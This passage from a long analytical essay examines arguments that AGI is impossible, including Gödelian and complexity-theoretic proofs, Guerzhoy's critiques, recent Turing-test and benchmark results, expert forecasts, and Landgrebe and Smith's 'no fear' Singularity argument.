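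Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers that this argument confuses what a system can prove with what it can do. In Conway's Game of Life, no general method can determine whether a pattern will ever settle down, yet a computer can easily compute each step. Undecidability would prevent a simulation of nature only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence that it does. Redden's comment is a short personal project, but the objection is correct and relies only on standard facts about computation.

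Faizal and colleagues also fail to derive any statement about a black hole from Gödel's theorem, which supplies an unprovable statement about whole numbers. Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove, of any particular string of symbols, that its complexity is above a certain level, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that prints the string. They misstate this theorem when they say that a formal system can't decide any statement above a certain complexity. The statement that a number with a trillion random digits equals itself is at least about as complex as the number, yet every ordinary system of arithmetic proves it.

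They also add their non-algorithmic source of truth by definition. They support it partly with the Lucas-Penrose argument, which has the gap already described, and partly with real discoveries about undecidable questions in physics. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every possible infinitely large material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But a computer can in principle calculate the energies of any finite piece of material from a description of its parts.

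Redden's distinction between proving and doing also applies to Lucas's machine. A robot that runs on a consistent formal system can't prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a mathematical impossibility, so no later discovery will change it. But the robot can still cook dinner, or change its plans when the oven breaks. Lucas himself called the question the machine can't answer a "niggling" one. An argument from this limit to the impossibility of AGI would have to show that coping with human life requires answering such questions, but most people cope without having heard of them.

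## The claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

A computable problem is intractable if every method of solving it takes too long. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that building AGI by machine learning is intractable. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. It follows that a program that behaves like a person exists, at least as a mathematical object, but they say that nobody can find it in a realistic time by learning from examples of what people do.

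### Problems that grow too fast

Suppose you want to invite some of your 40 acquaintances to a party, and they set conditions such as "Ann, Ben or Cal has to be there" and "Ben won't come if Dee does". You can check in a few minutes whether a guest list meets all the conditions. Finding one that does may take much longer, because there are about a trillion possible lists, and each extra acquaintance doubles the number. With 100 acquaintances, a computer checking a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them all.

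Computer scientists call a method *efficient* if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution, as with the guest list. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. The party problem and thousands of others are NP-hard.

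Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, which would mean that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved this. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats the question as open. Any claim that an NP-hard problem is intractable therefore depends on an unproven assumption. The theorem about AGI depends on a slightly stronger one, that even methods that make random choices can't solve every NP problem efficiently.

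### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will invent. Ingenia starts with a source of examples and a number K, the most memory the finished program may take up. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a friend's sneeze with "bless you". The situation and the response are both written as strings of 0s and 1s, and the situation's string is n digits long.

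The task is to produce a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation from the same source, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones that people might show in s. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random is human-like.

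If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, for example, a random choice is right 1% of the time. The program has to beat that by the margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², being right 1.01% of the time is enough. Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

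The *Ingenia Theorem* states that this task is intractable. According to van Rooij and colleagues, the theorem holds even though Ingenia can sample without bias, has error-free data, may use any method, has to meet only a very low standard and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Real engineers have messier data and higher ambitions, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real task is even harder.

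### How the proof works

The proof is a *reduction*. It shows that anyone who could do Ingenia's task efficiently could also efficiently solve a problem known to be NP-hard.

In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, you get a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. You also get a size limit k and a promise that either some efficient program within the limit predicts y from x every time, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are far apart.

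The reduction has five steps:

1. Suppose that a learning method M does Ingenia's task efficiently.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Call x the situation and y the behaviour, set K equal to k, and let M learn from the pairs.
3. Run M many times, so that you have many programs.
4. Test each program on new pairs from the same source, and keep the most accurate one.
5. If it beats a coin by a worthwhile margin, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

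If a perfect program exists, M has a reasonable chance of finding one on each run. Even if that chance is only 1%, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program within the limit can do better than random guessing, M can't produce one that does, and enough testing makes it unlikely that any of its programs scores well by luck. Running M repeatedly and testing its programs would therefore be an efficient way to get an answer that is almost certainly right. The assumption about NP rules this out, so M can't exist.

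### What the theorem would rule out

Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not show that AGI cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the task as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". Somebody might stumble on the right program, or reach it by a route other than learning from samples of behaviour. By contrast, Landgrebe and Smith think that no adequate model exists.

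Van Rooij and colleagues still draw strong practical conclusions. They say that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until somebody tests it rigorously. Building language, reasoning and perception separately would not help, in their view, because joining the parts efficiently would amount to doing the whole task efficiently. They also reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, because its proponents would have to show that the search will succeed in a realistic time. They are right that steady progress doesn't guarantee AGI, and that criticism doesn't depend on the theorem.

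### Whose behaviour does the method learn?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in step 2. Ingenia's method is assumed to learn what people do, but step 2 requires it to learn from whatever pairs the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still fail to learn from such pairs.

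The proof does work if M must succeed with every source that a computer can efficiently sample from, and Guerzhoy points out that the appendix describes M as learning "regardless of the distribution". Under that requirement, the theorem is about learning in general, so van Rooij and colleagues' name for the task, "AI-by-Learning", is misleading. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some rules that are easy to run are too hard to learn.

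Guerzhoy shows a flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof would then show, by the same steps, that learning to label those photographs is intractable. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified them well. The same reasoning would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

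The theorem's low standard leads to a similar absurdity. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of 24 letters and spaces. There are more than 10³⁴ such strings, and even if 10²⁴ of them would make sense at some point in a conversation, random typing would succeed less than once in ten billion tries. A program that always types "could you say that again" would fit perhaps one situation in a thousand, so it beats chance by a huge margin without learning anything. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet the standard, but this one-line program meets it on real human behaviour described in this way.

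According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only sources that a computer can efficiently sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little. A computer can efficiently produce endless gibberish that no person would utter, whereas a person playing chess mostly makes legal moves. For the same reason, he rejects the claim that an engineer's task must be harder than Ingenia's. Perfect data makes her task easier, but having to handle every source the proof covers may make it much harder.

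Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is that it would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. A repair might instead pick out some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble a message. But if the training examples show the intermediate steps, learning may become easy, and if they leave out something essential, the problem becomes unnatural. Nobody could learn to predict what a spy will write using a secret list of random numbers, and that failure is weak evidence about anyone's intelligence.

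The third obstacle is *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to favour some rules over others. The 2012 network looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. A proof that AGI is intractable would have to rule out every bias that might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone will find such a bias, and he says he has not proved AGI feasible.

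In a later article, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and say that they cannot scale. The theorem would support this only if combined with an argument that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

### Hard in the worst case

"NP-hard" describes the worst cases of a problem. The party problem shows how little this can tell you about the case in front of you. Suppose every condition mentions only two people:

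- Ann or Ben must come.
- Ben and Cal won't both come.
- Cal or Dee must come.
- Ann and Dee won't both come.

If you invite Ann, Dee stays away, so Cal must come, so Ben stays away, and all four conditions hold. If this had led to a contradiction, you would have left Ann out and followed the consequences of that instead. Each guess settles everything that follows from it, so 40 people need at most 80 guesses instead of checking a trillion lists. Conditions with three names stop this chain of deductions, because "Ann, Ben or Cal" still leaves a choice after you rule out Ann.

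Guerzhoy draws an analogy with this special case, which computer scientists call 2-SAT. Proving that the general party problem is NP-hard doesn't prove that your party is hard to arrange. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is hard to learn, though Guerzhoy adds that nobody has shown that it is easy.

A typical case may also be easier than the worst one. If the three-name conditions are random, with about two per person, simple methods quickly find a guest list even for thousands of people. With a little over four per person, the problem becomes much harder. Nobody knows whether, for NP problems in general, hardness in the worst case implies hardness in typical cases. Computer scientists use the name *Heuristica* for the possible world in which the worst cases are hard but typical ones are easy, and Hirahara says that a mild improvement to his result would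 rule it out.

His theorem also depends heavily on the size limit. In the "perfect" case, the program he has in mind only checks whether an odd number of certain digits in x are 1s. It is easy to find a rule of this sort that fits the examples, since each example gives an equation and a computer can solve the equations together, but it is hard to tell whether some *short* program would do the same job. Any such rule takes only about n bits to write down, one for each digit, so an engineer with that much memory could store it.

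Van Rooij and colleagues treat K as memory and say that Ingenia can buy more. In these hard cases, slightly more memory would make the learning easy. Hirahara explains that proving NP-hardness without a tight limit on the learner's program faces a fundamental obstacle.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. An NP-hardness theorem does concern how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and it gives no figure for any particular size. But banks encrypt their customers' payments because they expect certain calculations to take too long, and this expectation has practical consequences for learning too.

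### A short rule that is too hard to learn

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encode a message, but only the owner of a secret key can easily decode it. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used system, the owner publishes the number 33 and tells people to cube their message and send the remainder after dividing by 33. So 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31, and 5 becomes 26. To decode, the owner raises the received number to the seventh power and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which turns 31 back into 4.

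Now try to learn from examples whether the original message was odd or even:

| Coded number | Original |
|---|---|
| 8 | even |
| 31 | even |
| 26 | odd |
| 13 | odd |

You can make as many examples as you like by choosing messages and encoding them yourself. With 33, you could list every case. Real systems use numbers with more than 600 digits. For those, a learner that could predict "odd" or "even" noticeably better than guessing could be used to recover whole messages, which would break the code.

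Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, used this idea to prove that even some very simple kinds of rule are intractable to learn. These include formulas that combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", and machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Their result doesn't depend on how the learner expresses its answer, so using a huge neural network instead of a short formula wouldn't help. In this respect, it is stronger than a result that applies only to answers of limited size.

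Choosing which cases to ask about may not help either. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, showed that several kinds of rule stay intractable to learn even if the learner can pick any input and be told the answer.

These results need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, such as that factoring certain large numbers is hard. More generally, cryptographers need *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Hirahara and Nanashima note in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that nobody knows whether such functions must exist if typical NP problems are hard. Cryptography might therefore be impossible even if many other problems are intractable, a situation known as *Pessiland*.

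If the assumptions hold, they give stronger support to Turing's challenge to work out the Manchester program from its replies. Kearns and Valiant showed that a rule can be exact, short and quick to run, yet infeasible to find from examples. So even if Kant is right that everything in nature follows rules, someone who only observes the results might be unable to find even the short ones.

Human behaviour could contain rules like this, but there is no particular evidence that it does. Codes are hard to break because people design them to leave no useful patterns, whereas people who talk to one another usually want to be understood. A machine also wouldn't need to learn such a rule to cope as well as people do, since people can't decode coded messages without the key either.

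### Did nature solve the problem already?

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a different difficulty for the view that physical processes can't efficiently produce human-level language. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced people who use language. If producing human-level language is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than believe in such a coincidence.

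A third possibility follows from his own earlier reply. The general problem might be hard while the case nature faced was easy. Evolution also wasn't doing Ingenia's task, because it had no sample of human behaviour to match and whatever it produced would have counted as human.

Children are a better example, since they show that at least one physical system can feasibly learn human behaviour from a small sample. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children inherit much of what they need, and that engineers don't know how to supply it. That may well be true, but the difficulty would then lie in finding the right starting point, and their theorem doesn't show that engineers can't find it.

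### Later formal claims

Max Schlereth's *The Infinite Choice Barrier* is one of a series of 2025 writings in which he argues that AGI is mathematically impossible. In *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, posted under the name ICBTheory, he names three barriers: computability, entropy and complexity. His computability argument relies on Gödel and Turing. His entropy argument is that a signal "breaks down structurally" beyond a certain point, and his complexity argument is that most real-world problems are "fundamentally incompressible".

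A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Most strings are incompressible because there are so few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten binary digits. But the problems people deal with aren't random strings. Ordinary software can shrink a novel to less than half its size, because English is full of patterns. Where there is no pattern, as in a record of coin tosses, people can't find one either. To conclude from incompressibility that AGI is impossible, Schlereth would have to show that humans solve problems whose solutions no program of realistic size could produce.

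*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defends a more modest claim. It defines AGI relative to a range of tasks, how often each comes up and a budget of resources, among other things. Its main theorem is that an agent within such a budget can't, in general, determine whether it meets the definition, because the definition also covers tasks the agent has never seen. The paper concludes that a plan for AI to improve itself step by step is ill-posed if each version has to certify that its successor is general.

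According to the same paper, an agent may still keep improving on the tasks it can observe. A program could therefore rewrite itself, keep the changes that do well in tests, and end up meeting the definition without being able to prove that it does. People cannot prove this about themselves either, since nobody can check in advance how they would handle every problem they might face.

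## What each position led people to expect, and what happened

If AGI is impossible, the probability that someone will have built it by any given date is zero. Saba's view that the question is open implies neither a probability nor a date. Landgrebe and Smith quote Pennachin and Goertzel as calling AGI "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one, and people who see something as an engineering problem usually want to know when it will be finished. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029.

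### Allowing for doubt

Hardly anyone should be completely sure of an argument that combines physics, mathematics and neuroscience. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that Landgrebe and Smith's argument is sound. You also think that if it isn't sound, there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Your forecast for 2050 should then be

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

or 10%. The argument has cut your forecast from 50% to 10%, which is a large effect, but 10% is a long way from "never". If you were 99% sure of the argument, the answer would be 0.5%. To get below one in a thousand, you would have to be more than 99.8% sure.

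The 50% is a separate judgement. Finding a flaw in the argument removes one reason to think AGI is impossible, but AGI may still be too expensive, or nobody may discover the right method.

Late in 2025 the interviewer Adam Haman asked Landgrebe and Smith whether they were 100% certain. Kinsella, in *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Smith's answer that this doesn't matter, because "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery". Smith added that it would be rather boring to say they might be wrong. His answer gives a forecaster little to use, and it suggests that he says "impossible" partly because it is bold.

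### Earlier forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day in a 1965 report, and two years later an MIT program called MacHack beat him. He protested that he had only described what programs could do in 1965. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, so Dreyfus was closer on the timing than Simon and Newell.

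Dreyfus also expected AI based on explicit logical rules to stall, and it did. Landgrebe and Smith say he was right from the beginning. But Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, joked that Dreyfus should have called his book "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do". Even if Dreyfus was right about the systems of his time, his arguments may be a poor guide to systems that work differently.

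On the other side, Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo press release contrasted this with Landgrebe and Smith's "not by 2025, not ever". They were right about 2025, at least on any ordinary reading of Musk's claim, but the missed deadline provides very little evidence that AI will never surpass human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith misjudged the short term too. In the first edition they wrote that enthusiasm for AI was fading for the third time, after the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and that commercial users were already noticing. The book came out only a few months before ChatGPT, as Janna Hastings points out in *In Our Own Image* (2024), her introduction to a collection of essays about it. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more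 than the year before. Their main argument, though, doesn't depend on this judgment about the industry's enthusiasm.

### Crows and wasted money

Their claim that no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow is hard to check because there is no standard test for it. New Caledonian crows will drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach. A chatbot can explain why this works, but it can't live in a garden and find its own food. Which of them has the better "general cognitive performance" depends on how much weight you give each skill.

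A fair contest would use problems that crows can solve, listed before anyone saw the machine, and a robot that had not trained on them. If the robot did as well as the crows, the claim would be false. Solving the stone problem alone wouldn't be enough, because engineers could prepare for it.

The claim about money is even harder to test. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that if they are right, a significant fraction of AI funding "may be money down the drain", but they didn't say how large a fraction or by when. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier. Such results are weak evidence about whether AGI is possible, because investors can lose money on something that is possible, as many did with railways, and they can make money from AI that falls far short of AGI, which Landgrebe's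 own company sells.

### Can a machine hold a conversation?

Landgrebe and Smith's claim about conversation is much easier to check. In 2019 they rejected the idea that anyone could build a computer that would "emulate human conversational behaviour". They wrote that more than fifty years of trying had produced nothing close to this, which was a reasonable assessment. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ran from 1991 to 2019 without ever awarding its silver medal, which was for a program that fooled half the judges.

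Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen then tested language models at the University of California, San Diego, using a version of the Turing test in which the interrogator chats with a person and a program at the same time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that nearly 500 people took part. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators judged that it, not the real person, was the human 73% of the time. Without these instructions, the figure fell to 36%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was judged human 23% of the time.

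These chats lasted five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that Turing's rules set no time limit, and that an interrogator in a hurry may ask easier questions. They ran their own test in New Zealand with no time limit, and interrogators spotted the machine in 36 of 37 games.

The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Turing had asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as in this game, so their error rate here serves as the pass mark.

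| Who was pretending | Length of game | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 5 minutes | 27% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 5 minutes | 64% |
| GPT-5, playing a character | 15 minutes | 41% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | no limit, 14 minutes on average | 97% |
| A man, as a woman | no limit, 24 minutes on average | 43% |
| ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | no limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |

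Temtsin and colleagues describe a longer repeat of the San Diego test, shown in the third row. GPT-5 matched the men in New Zealand, although different people were judging.

The New Zealand result doesn't show that more time helps interrogators identify machines. The length of a game made no significant difference to whether the interrogator was right. The model's age or its instructions could explain the result just as well. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and it was instructed to write formally and keep its answers to two sentences, which is not how most students chat.

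In *Cultural Competence in Context*, the source of the table's last row, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected the machine to fail. Language models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Each judge typed questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers side by side, and explained each choice. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

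Many judges looked for slang and sloppy grammar as signs of a human. One pointed to a missing comma and a colloquial word. Judges who relied on such clues were wrong more often than right. Questions that exploited known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better.

After the San Diego study, Bergen had suggested that models can seem human but may not be able to work out how to do so. The researchers in Finland gave ChatGPT the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions. It used those instructions in every game, apart from a rule about the length of its answers.

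The Finnish study included so few games that its results are compatible with judges being right as little as a third of the time in the long run, or as much as two thirds. The games were also less thorough than their length suggests, because judges asked only about five questions on average. Segersven and Henttonen note that in an earlier test with rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

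In 2019, before machines began to pass the Turing test, Landgrebe and Smith said that passing it as Turing described it would not be a useful criterion for AGI. They also claimed only that machines can't master conversation "in its full generality", and a typed chat with a stranger leaves out tone of voice, pauses and everything friends know about each other. But they made an exception only for "highly restricted contexts", and these interrogators could ask about anything they liked, so anyone who used the 2019 paper to predict the next seven years would have been surprised.

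### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can beat people at games with fixed rules. But Smith told the University at Buffalo press office that this doesn't mean machines can "discover" the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as human brains do every day. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests part of this ability. It puts the player into small computer games without explaining the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of them.

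When the ARC-AGI-3 test was released, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and determines, among other things, how it keeps track of what has happened. The lower score comes from a harness that the foundation uses for every company's models so that it can compare them. The higher score comes from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the higher score matters more here because Landgrebe and Smith's claim covers every possible machine, including a model with a good memory system.

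The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, even if the player has to discover the rules. Landgrebe and Smith can say that they expect machines to do well in such worlds. The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

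Landgrebe and Smith never said that machines couldn't do this, so it doesn't refute them. But it makes it hard to accept their later claim, in a reply to critics, that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material. If a new theorem counts as part of those contents because older mathematics was in the training material, it is hard to see what a human mathematician does differently.

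Machines still fail at less clearly defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

### What would change their minds?

In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith asked whether ChatGPT had really changed anything and answered "certainly not". They didn't think anything ever would. They say ChatGPT is still narrow AI and doesn't know what its own words mean. In the podcast notes *Show Notes for Episode 3*, Landgrebe similarly says that language models pick up surface regularities and sound intelligent without grasping meaning in open contexts.

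But if a program that can discuss chess, algebra and divorce law counts as "narrow", you can no longer infer much from that label about what a program can do.

The point about meaning may well be right, but it addresses a different question. Landgrebe and Smith said in 2019 that they were asking only whether machines can interpret complex texts and engage in dialogue with people, not whether machines can be conscious. That is a question about performance, which tests can help answer. If every success counts as surface regularity, no test could count against their claim, and it would no longer be a prediction about what machines will fail to do.

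They have offered a few testable examples. They say that nobody can build a machine that looks after young children in a playground, or one that silences a heckler with a witty reply. In the interview with Haman, Smith also predicted that nobody will build a machine that can beat people at poker when the players can see each other.

As stated, this prediction may already be false. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker without seeing anyone's face. It would probably still win if the other players could see each other, since a program has no face to give it away and can ignore everyone else's. Smith presumably means that no machine will learn to read its opponents. Researchers could test that by having a program play thousands of hands with a camera and thousands without one. If it won noticeably more with the camera, he would be wrong.

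Even a fair test rarely settles such a question at once, but it should change how sure people are. Take the person who was 80% sure of the argument. Suppose they thought that a machine had a 10% chance of passing a long conversation test if the argument was sound, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. Then a machine passes. The two possibilities now have weights of

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

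These are equal, so the person should now be only 50% sure of the argument. If nothing else changes, their forecast of AGI by 2050 rises from 10% to 25%. Someone who thought the argument ruled out such a pass would have to give up the argument. Someone who thought a pass equally likely whether or not the argument was right could stay at 80%, but then they never took the argument to bear on such tests.

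### What researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the report of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. In the report's survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey question was only about current approaches, so this figure doesn't show that three quarters of researchers sided with Landgrebe and Smith, though people sometimes quote it that way. Somebody who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2035 could also answer "very unlikely", and so could Saba. The survey also came before most of the test results described above.

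The Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader question in April and May 2026. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median date among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, is 2047. The experts' two figures together give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

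The institute required a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This standard is stricter than Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI in one way, since most people couldn't meet it, but looser in another, because a system could qualify without being able to carry a tray across a crowded room.

These numbers limit the probability that the median expert can consistently give to AGI being impossible. An 80% chance of AGI leaves at most a 20% chance that it is impossible. The real figure is probably lower, because some of that 20% must cover wars, delays and arguments about definitions.

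Experts can agree and still be wrong. The same institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Most of these experts have probably never studied Landgrebe and Smith's argument, so the survey shows how few people the argument has persuaded but doesn't show whether it is sound.

### From "no AGI" to "no fear"

The subtitle of Landgrebe and Smith's book is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. "Relax," they tell the reader in the foreword. "Machines will not rule the world." They get there by a second argument, about the *Singularity*, the supposed moment after which nobody can control or reverse the development of AI:

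1. A Singularity requires an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
2. At least at first, that AI would need help from people, and would have to persuade them to give it.
3. Only an AGI could do this.
4. AGI is impossible, so the Singularity is impossible.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because a program that is excellent at software and good at persuasion might satisfy the first two steps and still be very bad at looking after children. Even if the whole argument works, it removes only one reason to be afraid.

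Fjelland, an emeritus professor at the University of Bergen, agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI will never exist, but he thinks computers may still rule the world in a figurative sense. He mentions propaganda, the loss of satisfying jobs, and surveillance, none of which requires AGI. He worries most about what he calls the degeneration effect, in which people lose skills they stop using.

One of his examples is a plane that crashed near Buffalo in 2009, though he gives the year as 1989. The autopilot switched itself off as the plane was losing lift. The captain took over and pulled the controls back when he should have pushed them forward to gain speed, and everyone on board died. Another example is the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship on its way from Bermuda to Boston in 1995. Its satellite navigation lost contact with the antenna, and the ship drifted off course for more than a day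 before it ran aground. An officer failed to see an important buoy and didn't report this, because he trusted the equipment.

These two accidents don't show that automation does more harm than good, and flying became much safer over the decades in which autopilots spread. But they do show that people can come to harm by relying on machines that aren't intelligent at all, since nobody would call an autopilot from 2009 an AGI. Fjelland expects similar harm from chatbots. Students who let a program write for them may never learn to organise their own thoughts, and may not notice what they are missing.

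Landgrebe and Smith replied that their book is about whether people can create intelligence and that they prefer to leave cultural criticism to others, though they agreed that drivers are losing the ability to read maps. Limiting the book's subject this way is reasonable, but it doesn't support the subtitle. Fjelland suggests that they change the title and remove the subtitle and the last page, where they say they are confident that new occupations will replace the ones machines take over.

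The Astral Codex Ten reviewer thinks Landgrebe and Smith's argument might even be a reason for more fear. People already build complicated things they don't understand. If nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict it, nobody can prove that an intelligent machine of that kind is safe. Landgrebe and Smith aren't worried, because they think no such machine will ever exist. But a reader who is only 80% sure they are right, and who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2050, has good reason to want some precautions.
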